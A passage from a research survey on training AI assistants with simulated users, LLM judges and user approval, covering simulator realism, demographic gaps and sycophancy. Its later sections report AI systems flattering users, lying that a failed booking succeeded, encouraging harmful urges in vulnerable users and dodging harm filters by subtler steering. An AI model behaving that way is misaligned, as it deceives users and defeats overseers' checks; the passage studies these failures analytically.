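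On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced much of how people solve problems, such as asking for alternatives and rejecting a proposed fix. But it didn't write the terse, businesslike messages that people do, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom show. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to imitate particular people, its messages were also wordy, heavily hedged, and hardly more human than those of a model with 8 billion parameters.

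Mixing simulators helped a little. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation, the divergence fell to 0.226. For writing, mixing Gemini with UserLM-8B reduced the divergence to 0.401. Mixing two simulators that behaved alike did not help.

The study probably overstates the gap somewhat, because the real users talked to older ChatGPT models while the simulated users talked to a much newer assistant. Real users would also complain less, and about different things, if they had a better assistant. The comparison between real users doesn't have this problem, because both groups talked to ChatGPT.

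HumanLM-opinion was nearly the best simulator for coding, but it ranked last of 31 on the User-Sim Index, with a score of 46.9. A simulator can evidently resemble people in one setting and not in another, so a single score is weak evidence of how it will do elsewhere.

### Whom simulated users resemble

A simulator can match users on average and still misrepresent particular groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested this with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant completed four of 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, with about 40 people in most combinations of dialect and age.

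The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, where the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

The team chose the 18 tasks so that the agent's success with simulated users, also played by GPT-4o, averaged 50 percent. The simulated average was therefore about right for one group of Americans and 11 points too high for the other. The simulation was less accurate when Seshadri and colleagues grouped the tasks into six levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between simulated and human success across the levels. That average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers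 of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians and 18.9 for Indians.

Some of this error comes from how the team defined difficulty. A task counted as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs. An agent that can do a task 30 percent of the time will still fail five times in a row about 17 percent of the time, so some tasks were probably labeled hardest by chance. We would therefore expect the success rate on these tasks to be above zero in any new test, with people or with models. With Americans, it was 30.8 percent. This affects every group alike, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

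Conversations with people and with simulated users also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They held the agent alone responsible for 49 percent of the failures with simulated users but 24 percent of those with people. With people, the usual cause was the user, who might misunderstand the task or follow only part of it. A developer who looked only at simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and might overlook how badly it handles a confused user.

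An assistant trained with a simulator like this would interact mostly with simulations of the kind of user it already serves best. That could widen the gap between groups, but the study examined only the use of simulators in evaluation, not in training.

### Whether simulated users rate like people

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants filled in a survey about the agent after each τ-bench conversation, and language models then rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1, the model the study looked at most closely, rated the agent much more generously than people did. Its average was 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale of how human the agent seemed, which is more than half the range, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale of willingness to use the agent again. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

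Generous ratings from simulated users are a serious problem for measuring user satisfaction. They matter less in training with GRPO, where adding the same bonus to every response's reward has no effect. For training, we need to know whether simulated users rank responses as people would, and an average difference in scores doesn't show that.

Naous and colleagues measured correlation instead, on held-out WildChat conversations. Their largest trained simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.42 for a prompted model of the same size. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred those reference ratings from logs that included the user's next message. When Gemini played the user and rated the response without that message, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.49 with its own reference ratings. Much of what it had inferred about the user's opinion evidently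 came from that message.

A model can also judge well while behaving unlike a person. *AutoSim* (2026) examines simulated users of conversational search. Search systems ranked by a language model's relevance judgements came out in nearly the same order as when human assessors judged relevance, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91. When the same model played the searcher, it wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and its queries almost never retrieved the same passages as theirs. The agreement with assessors is encouraging for simulated ratings, but the assessors were not the people searching, and ranking whole systems is easier than rating one answer for one user.

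### When the database and the customer disagree

A developer who distrusts simulated ratings could train on τ-bench's own reward, which is 1 if the final database is correct and 0 if not. But Zhou and colleagues found that participants were about as likely to report success when this check failed as when it passed. They judged the agent successful in 70.6 percent of conversations with a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those with a reward of 1. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were also nearly the same for both rewards.

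Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward misses what users care about, which is partly true. The reward gives full marks to an agent that correctly refuses a refund, even if the agent does so clumsily and the customer may leave unhappy. The benchmark also has some known errors in its tasks and rewards.

But the customers can be wrong too, because they cannot see the database. If an agent exchanges the wrong item and says everything is done, they have no reason to complain. A real customer would find out when the parcel arrived, but participants filled in the survey immediately and never received one. The weak relationship between reward and approval may therefore reflect a fault in either measure, and a developer would probably want to keep both.

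### One assistant, several training partners

Suh and colleagues tested what happens when a simulator trains an assistant. They began with one small assistant, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy with each simulated user. The two LLM judges, their rubric and the training algorithm were the same every time. In the main experiment, four simulators used the same underlying model with 14 billion parameters:

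- The basic role-player followed a prompt to act as a user, and wrote every message.
- The second role-player began with a real user's opening message from WildChat and wrote the rest.
- The third did the same, with a random persona for each goal.
- The fine-tuned simulator had learned from users' messages in WildChat. It also began with a real opening message.

Each training run involved about 100,000 simulated conversations.

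The team then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement on a topic they chose from a list. For at least five turns, each participant saw responses from two unnamed assistants side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from there. The study compared only three assistants: the original, the one trained with the basic role-player and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. A tie counts as half a win.

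| Comparison | Win rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-player, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-player made no detectable difference to people, although it raised the judges' average score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator. The improvement was smaller with other simulators. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with the role-player scored 72.9, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5. The team also built a test simulator from later WildChat conversations. Neither assistant had trained with it, and they scored 73.0 and 82.8 respectively.

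A likely explanation is that the role-player's follow-up messages were too tidy. The gap between the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the one trained with the second role-player grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator went on. That simulator's later messages were harder to deal with, and only the first assistant had been trained on them. Participants in the human study described this assistant as more personal and attentive to context, though its replies were sometimes too long. They found the other assistant thorough but stiff.

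The two simulators in the human study differed in more than fine-tuning. The basic role-player invented its opening messages, while the fine-tuned simulator started from real ones, so some of the benefit may come from more realistic requests. The team did not test the other two role-players' assistants with people, but it compared all the assistants on WildBench, where three other LLM judges checked each response against the task's requirements.

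| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original assistant) | 51.1% | n/a |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| None, but trained on single responses to real conversations | 61.0% | 67.9% |

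The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the basic role-player by 7.9 points. Real opening messages alone accounted for 3.0 of those points. Fine-tuning helped beyond that, since the fine-tuned simulator's assistant also did better than both assistants trained with real openings.

The last row may matter most to a developer. This assistant was trained without a simulator. It wrote the next response to real conversations cut off after one of the user's messages, and was rewarded on that response alone. It did about as well as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, which won 50.7 percent of direct comparisons between the two. WildBench suits this kind of training because it also tests a single response to an existing conversation. In longer conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to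 2.2 points higher out of 100. People didn't compare the two assistants, so it is uncertain whether the expensive step of simulating whole conversations is worthwhile for a developer who already has logs.

### Larger simulators, and tasks with correct answers

Using a larger model as the role-player hardly helped. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the third role-player with newer Qwen3 models, the share of requirements met went from 57.7 percent to 57.5 percent with the 14-billion-parameter model and 59.2 percent with the 32-billion-parameter one. They suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but no more like a user.

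Fine-tuned simulators gained more from size. Assistants trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 percent of requirements, respectively. The gain from 7 to 14 billion was not statistically significant, but the 32-billion simulator's assistant beat the 14-billion simulator's in 56.8 percent of comparisons. Even the smallest fine-tuned simulator did better than a role-playing simulator more than four times its size.

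The choice of simulator made the most difference in open-ended tasks. Compared with the basic role-player, the fine-tuned simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-play and 10.2 in editing. The choice made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues reason that success there depends mostly on the assistant's ability to solve the problem, which practice with realistic users does not teach. Such practice might still help an assistant handle a programmer's vague or changing requirements, but a test that asks for a single response would not show this.

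The simulators ranked in the same order when the team started with an even smaller assistant. But each result comes from a single training run, and the intervals don't include the variation between runs. Both assistants were also far smaller than the ones companies deploy.

Other work suggests that role-players are sometimes useful. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes UserRL, which trained an agent with simulated users in tasks such as travel planning. The agent outperformed proprietary models, and tests with people confirmed the result. CollabLLM, which Wu and colleagues trained with a prompted user, also raised satisfaction in a test with people. Suh and colleagues took the prompt for their basic role-player from CollabLLM, but CollabLLM had a larger assistant and a different reward. A prompted user may be good enough when the reward itself encourages useful questions.

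### The reward stayed the same

The experiment by Suh and colleagues shows that logs of real users can improve the simulated user's side of the conversation. It doesn't show that reward models need those logs, because the reward in every run came from the same two LLM judges, neither of which had learned from users' reactions.

The result supports using LLM judges. When they scored realistic conversations with only a general rubric for helpfulness, training on their scores produced an assistant that people preferred. However, the judges had the advantage of being given the simulated user's goal.

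To test whether logs improve the reward, a developer could train two assistants with the same simulator, one using LLM judges and the other using a reward model trained on logs, such as WildReward. People would then compare the two assistants. Suh and colleagues instead kept the reward fixed and used several simulators.

### Resemblance and usefulness for training

UserLM-8B, like the simulator that worked best for Suh and colleagues, was trained on users' messages in WildChat. It scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, while GPT-4o scored 71.2 with only a prompt. If the index measures resemblance to people, a simulator that resembles them less may be more useful for training.

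This could happen because a simulator's usefulness depends on the situations it creates, which many measures of resemblance don't capture. Suppose one simulated nurse writes with perfect grammar and too many thanks, but doesn't mention the licence until the assistant asks. Another types like a real nurse, but lists every requirement in the first message. The second might score higher on style, even though the first gives the assistant a reason to learn to ask.

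But the two results come from very different settings. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions that include names, order numbers and conditions, while UserLM-8B learned to work from a short summary of a goal. Zhou and colleagues attribute its low score to poor instruction-following. It averaged 4.8 strings such as order numbers or email addresses per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. However, it scored 80.0 on error reaction, the third best of the 31 simulators. Suh and colleagues warn that their own simulator would also struggle with τ-bench's long instructions, and that people talk to customer service differently from how they chat.

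The two studies also used different simulators. UserLM-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained from a base model, while Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions. Neither study tested the other's simulator.

Mehri and colleagues' results make the conflict look smaller. On writing tasks, UserLM-8B was the closest of 24 simulators to real users, though overlap with its training data may have helped. The 283 participants also did writing tasks. Simulators of this kind may resemble people in open-ended chat, where they are also useful for training, but fail at customer service, where Suh and colleagues didn't try them. If so, resemblance to people and usefulness for training would go together within each setting.

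A small analysis by Suh and colleagues suggests that whether simulated users can stand in for people depends on what we measure. They compared their simulators with real WildBench users on nine measures, then assessed the assistant each simulator had produced. Simulators whose messages were closer to people's in meaning and length, and which ended conversations at more similar points, tended to produce better assistants. Similarity in average word length and capitalisation showed no such link. With only eight simulators and nine measures, some of the links could be due to chance.

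Phan and colleagues argue for testing both properties, and they did so for MIMESIS. They measured its resemblance to people, and they also trained one agent with it and another with GPT-5.5 as the user. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine simulated users that neither agent had encountered in training. This result is reassuring only if the nine simulators differ from one another. Mehri and colleagues found nearly the same behaviour in 30 percent of pairwise comparisons between simulators, so an agent could do well with many of them by learning to handle a single kind of user. The nine tests also included no people.

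## Whether users' approval is the right thing to train for

LLM judges and simulated users fall short partly because they mispredict what people will approve of. Critics of user satisfaction as a target raise a problem that better prediction would not solve and could make worse. Their argument rests on four claims:

- People often prefer flattery and agreement to an honest answer.
- People cannot always check whether an answer is right, or whether an agent did what it reported.
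- People usually react before they learn how things turned out.
- Training will find and reinforce responses that win approval in these ways.

Suppose the nurse has quarrelled with a ward manager and asks the assistant who was right. A crude reward model that scores only relevance and grammar gives a frank answer and a flattering one the same score. A more accurate model of satisfaction has learned that users like to hear they were right, so it scores the flattering answer higher. If the nurse was at fault, training with the second model produces a worse assistant than training with the first, even though the second predicts satisfaction more accurately.

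Anderson and colleagues accept that the argument is weaker for tasks such as coding, where users can judge success immediately. For other tasks, studies described earlier support the claim about checking. People who played customers often approved of an agent that had failed the database check, and searchers' ratings of a summary had little relation to whether its sources supported it.

### Whether people prefer to hear that they are right

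Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the claim about flattery. They found that 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done 49 percent more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. Because the team chose only posts with that verdict, any error by a model counts as siding with the poster, but an error rate of about one in two is still high.

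The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of the posts, then read a reply to it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the team instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable.

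The table shows how much the agreeable version changed participants' answers, compared with the disapproving one. All the scales run from 1 to 7.

| Participant's answer | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The response was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
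| I would use this source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore gave higher ratings to the responses that made them less willing to apologise. The preference was modest. The spread of ratings in the third experiment suggests that, if we randomly picked one participant who had talked to the agreeable version and one who had talked to the other, the first would have given the higher rating about 59 percent of the time. But training can amplify a small, consistent preference, as it did with goodbyes at Meta.

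The final experiments also compared only two extremes. The team had tried neutral replies but dropped them because people often read them as agreement. A tactful answer that explained both sides might have pleased people as much as flattery. In the third experiment, the team deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right to refuse to apologise.

The content of a reply mattered more than its wording. In the first experiment, people felt equally right whether the replies were warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. A developer who trained away exclamation marks and compliments could therefore leave the more harmful kind of sycophancy in place. Participants also described the agreeable version as objective about as often as the disapproving one, and people who mistake agreement for an impartial opinion have little reason to rate it lower.

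### Ratings before and after the consequences

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in which users chose what to ask and whether to rate the answer. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to believe false things, make value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy. In others, it declared a user's partner abusive, or wrote romantic messages that the user appeared to send word for word.

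Anthropic found that severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. A language model classified the conversations, and the team checked its classifications against human labels.

The team classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

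The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs of actual harm. Users who seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts gave a thumbs-up less often than average. Some had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives and then wrote that they regretted it. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs-up more often than average, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

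Some of the fall in ratings follows from the method, because expressions of regret were among the classifier's criteria. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and we can't tell how the same user would have rated a more careful response. People who bring personal problems may simply give more thumbs-up, although the team found the same pattern across all subject areas. Cheng and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning people to responses at random. Together, the two studies make a fairly good case that people reward some responses that harm them.

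### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

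The company did not give the weights, but an invented example shows how a small change in them can matter. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 2 points higher on predicted approval. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer's total is lower:

0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is higher:

0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2

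OpenAI's usual tests did not reveal the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the model because users had responded well. According to a New York Times investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

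The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode shows that a model can score well on user approval and still be unacceptable to its own developer. It is weaker evidence that training on approval caused the problem. OpenAI pointed to several changes acting together, each of which had looked beneficial alone, and said only that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. To isolate the cause, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs reward and compare the two models, but it reports no such test.

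User approval had also shaped GPT-4o before this update. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI had trained the model on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Some staff had warned that overusing this data could make the model unsafe.

### Training on users who reward harm

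In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when user feedback is the only reward. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual responses labelled good or bad and so suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model talked to simulated users, and a language model predicted how those users would rate its responses. The researchers then trained the Llama model on the responses with especially high or low ratings, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

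They built four settings in which they expected approval and benefit to conflict:

| Setting | What simulated users liked | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Help with a booking | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | To lie that the booking had succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking |
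| Advice on a risky action | Having taken the action, which put them in a good mood | To leave out the risks, so that more users took the action |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model already had safety training and seldom behaved this way, except in some of the risky-action conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same pattern occurred in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

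In the booking setting, users gave good ratings because they could not see that the booking tool had failed. This doesn't require gullible users, so the setting may be the most realistic of the four. The therapy setting depends more on unusual users, since many people would prefer sound advice to encouragement in a dangerous habit. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in this setting into a vulnerable group, who rewarded encouragement, and an ordinary group, who did not. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group, and it behaved properly with everyone else.

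### Why a few users are enough

An invented example shows why this raises the average reward. Suppose a policy talks to 1,000 users, 20 of whom are vulnerable, and the chance of a thumbs-up is as follows:

| | Sound advice | Harmful encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| 980 ordinary users | 80% | 10% |
| 20 vulnerable users | 20% | 90% |

A policy that gives everyone sound advice gets 788 thumbs-up, 784 from ordinary users and 4 from vulnerable ones. A policy that gives everyone harmful encouragement gets only 98 + 18 = 116. A policy that gives sound advice to ordinary users and harmful encouragement to vulnerable ones gets the most, 784 + 18 = 802. If a developer ran an A/B test of this policy against the first, approval would rise from 78.8 to 80.2 percent, and the developer might well release it.

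Training reinforces harmful encouragement only if the policy recognises vulnerable users fairly reliably. In this example, the encouragement gains 0.7 thumbs-up for each vulnerable user who receives it and loses 0.7 for each ordinary one, so it increases total approval only if more than half of the recipients are vulnerable. If the policy encourages all 20 vulnerable users and 10 ordinary ones by mistake, it still gains 7 thumbs-up. If it encourages 30 ordinary users by mistake, it loses 7, and training would discourage the behaviour.

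Williams and colleagues made vulnerable users easy to recognize by giving them backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The policy also learned to target them when the backgrounds differed in other ways. Real users reveal a lot about themselves too, especially to an assistant that remembers earlier conversations.

All of these users were simulated, and the researchers designed the vulnerable ones to reward harm. The experiment shows the effect of training on such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly training and deploying these models with real people would be very costly and might be unethical. They cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. That supports the general mechanism, but the annotators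 were not users seeking help, and the study did not test whether a model would single out vulnerable people.

The Claude ratings suggest that some real users approve of harmful responses, though perhaps far fewer than 2 percent. If 1 in 1,300 training examples came from such a conversation, a run with a million examples would still include about 770 of them. Williams and colleagues report little sign that the effect faded when they reduced the share of vulnerable users below 2 percent.

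### Attempts to prevent the manipulation

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75 percent of the training data.

They then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it rated harmful before training. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm, as well as using the removed responses as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced the harm, but none worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from lying about failed bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect, because a good travel assistant might ask the same thing.

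Standard safety tests also missed much of the problem. After training, the harmful policies often scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the scores no longer differed, because the tests did not reproduce the conversations in which the policy behaved harmfully. Adding safety training improved the test scores but left the harmful therapy responses largely in place. A developer who uses approval as a reward would therefore need to read conversations from the training data, particularly highly rated ones on personal subjects.

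### Combining approval with other rewards

Supporters of user data can reply that nobody should train on approval alone. Meta's heart experiment kept most of the weight on helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI's primary reward had evidently restrained sycophancy before the update weakened it. Still, the right balance doesn't look easy to find in either case, since Meta's helpfulness scores fell even with hearts weighted at only 0.1.

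Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each. They then picked responses by best-of-N sampling with increasing N, which selects more strongly for responses the reward model scores highly. The share of disempowering responses did not change substantially.

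This result offers some support for mixed rewards, because a model trained only on thumbs ratings might have raised that share. But the reward model did not consistently choose the less harmful responses available. The prompts were also artificial, and the language model that identified disempowering responses was inconsistent.

A second reward can counter only the harms it detects. A rubric that penalises flattery, like the one Moonshot used for Kimi K2, can lower the score of an answer that opens with a compliment. It is less likely to catch an answer that calmly tells the nurse the ward manager was at fault, because the judge has only the nurse's account.

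### Asking later and measuring outcomes

If users give feedback too soon, a developer could collect it later. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Sharma and colleagues also recommend training on long-term outcomes, and suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time.

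The easiest long-term signal to collect is whether people come back. In Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the company tracks this because it shows ChatGPT is useful enough to return to. That is often true, but people also return to an assistant that flatters them, so return rates can reward the same faults as other measures of approval. In the experiment with real conflicts, participants were 13 percent more inclined to use the agreeable version again. A study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that extended daily use of ChatGPT was associated with worse outcomes for users. This is only a correlation, and unhappy people may use chatbots more, but it is a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of benefit.

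Asking users for a second rating a week later should work better for advice they have acted on than for false beliefs, which they may never discover. The ratings from users who regretted sending Claude's messages suggest that the second rating would differ from the first. Many users would also ignore the request, so the second ratings would have the same selection problem as thumbs ratings.

A developer could also measure what happened to the user. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use that did this, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Such trials can show whether an assistant helps people overall, but they give little guidance on any single response. Suppose 20 percent of job applicants who use one version of the assistant get an interview, compared with 25 percent of those who use another. To detect that difference reliably, a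 developer would need about 1,100 applicants for each version. That is feasible for comparing two assistants, but a developer can learn almost nothing about one letter from whether the nurse who sent it got an interview, because the result also depends on the other applicants and the hospital.

Outcomes are easier to use when they arrive quickly and have few other causes, as when code passes its tests or a booking appears in the airline's system. If the reward had checked the reservation, the booking policy would have gained nothing by lying. For relationships, health and careers, the case for delayed rewards still rests mostly on argument. The studies of Claude and of sycophancy measured what approval misses, but they did not test whether training an assistant on delayed signals serves people better.

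### Using approval as a check

Another proposal is to leave approval out of the reward and use it only to test the finished model. A model that was never trained for approval has had less opportunity to learn to win undeserved approval, so its ratings should be more informative.

However, approval did serve as a check on the GPT-4o update, and the update passed. Bad ratings are probably more informative than good ones. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, while a thumbs-up may come from a user who was flattered or missed an error. A developer could investigate any fall in approval but not treat a rise as proof of improvement. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over issues such as deception or personality even when A/B tests look good, and to adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

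Repeatedly checking for users' approval can also make it a target. If a company always releases the version that users like best out of ten, then builds the next ten from that one, it is selecting for approval as training would, only more slowly.

All of these alternatives require someone other than the user to decide what counts as a benefit. Han and colleagues objected to annotators' ratings for this reason, and their objection applies here too. Sharma and colleagues themselves argue that people have to discover their own values, and that a well-meaning assistant can disempower users by substituting its own values for theirs. They also accept that people sometimes have good reason to defer to others. A nurse who asks for a finished letter and doesn't want to discuss career goals is not necessarily making a mistake. The critics' case is strongest where users would object if they knew more,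 as with the false booking, and weaker where an outsider merely disapproves of what users want.

### How laboratories describe their use of approval

Large developers say they do not treat users' approval as the whole reward. OpenAI's 2025 account lists whether users like a response alongside correctness, helpfulness, safety and fit with its published rules for model behaviour. Meta's chat-character team is more restrictive. According to its 2026 report, it keeps predicted reactions out of the direct reward.

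Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic and other institutions, wrote in January 2026 that human feedback is still central to post-training in general, alongside synthetic data generated from written principles. They warn that training reward models on thumbs ratings could create bad incentives, but they do not say whether Anthropic does this.

Commercial pressure may push companies to favour users' approval. In its account of OpenAI's response to competition from Google in late 2025, the Wall Street Journal reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, referred to user signals in a memo to staff. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success. A company that limits the role of approval in its reward model can still select for approval when it chooses which version to release.

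## How much real data is needed, how fresh it must be, and who can collect it

A developer who wants to learn from users can download public conversation logs. Running a live product costs far more, but only a live product shows how people react to the developer's own model. Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how quickly logs become less useful and how much a developer can learn from a small amount of real data.

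### Why logs age

A log records reactions to whichever model people were using at the time. If an old assistant padded every cover letter and users complained, a reward model trained on those logs learns to penalise padding. A policy trained with that reward model then writes much shorter letters and sometimes drops a qualification. The old assistant rarely cut that much, so the logs contain few complaints about missing qualifications, and the reward model has little data for predicting how users would react to such omissions.

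In the formal account in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model can't reproduce people's judgements exactly, so it fits them best on responses like those in its data, which the original policy wrote. As training moves the policy away from those responses, the fit gets worse. Collecting more reactions to the original policy's responses doesn't solve the problem, because training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data of that kind.

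A developer without a product can still keep the responses fresh, as Peng and colleagues did by using WildReward to score new responses from the current policy, but the user reactions behind the scores remain old. Studies of preference training differ on how much fresh responses help. In *CroCo* (2026), a model trained on another model's responses gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing, much less than when it trained on its own. But *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that the small model Phi-2 got worse when it trained on its own responses, perhaps because too few of them were good.

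### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Fresh reactions are harder to get, because people have to use the current model. The coding tool Cursor has built part of its training around this. (The tool now belongs to SpaceX and is called Grok Build, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*.) In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on live use:

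1. Software in the editor records what users do with Composer's work.
2. The team collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards.
3. An algorithm adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The team runs the new version on its benchmarks to check that nothing has got noticeably worse.
5. If the results are good, users get the new version and the cycle starts again.

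A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version in training. A cycle this short works because users usually react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but more informative as agents take on longer tasks, since users will judge a finished result.

In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose 2.28 percent, the share of users' follow-ups that expressed dissatisfaction fell 3.13 percent, and responses arrived 10.3 percent faster. The company was testing its own product, and it gives no starting rates, numbers of users or margins of error. Part of the reward depended on edits, so the tests may measure much the same thing that training rewarded. A kept edit can also contain an unnoticed bug.

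Small improvements like these take a lot of data to detect. Suppose 10 percent of conversations contain a dissatisfied follow-up, and an update cuts that share by 3.13 percent, to about 9.7 percent. A developer would need roughly 140,000 conversations with each version to detect the difference reliably. Training also takes a lot of data, because a single reaction depends on much besides the quality of the response. Jackson and colleagues report that they need large batches even with fresh data. They expect older data to make training harder still and to increase the risk of overoptimisation.

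### Two exploits and their fixes

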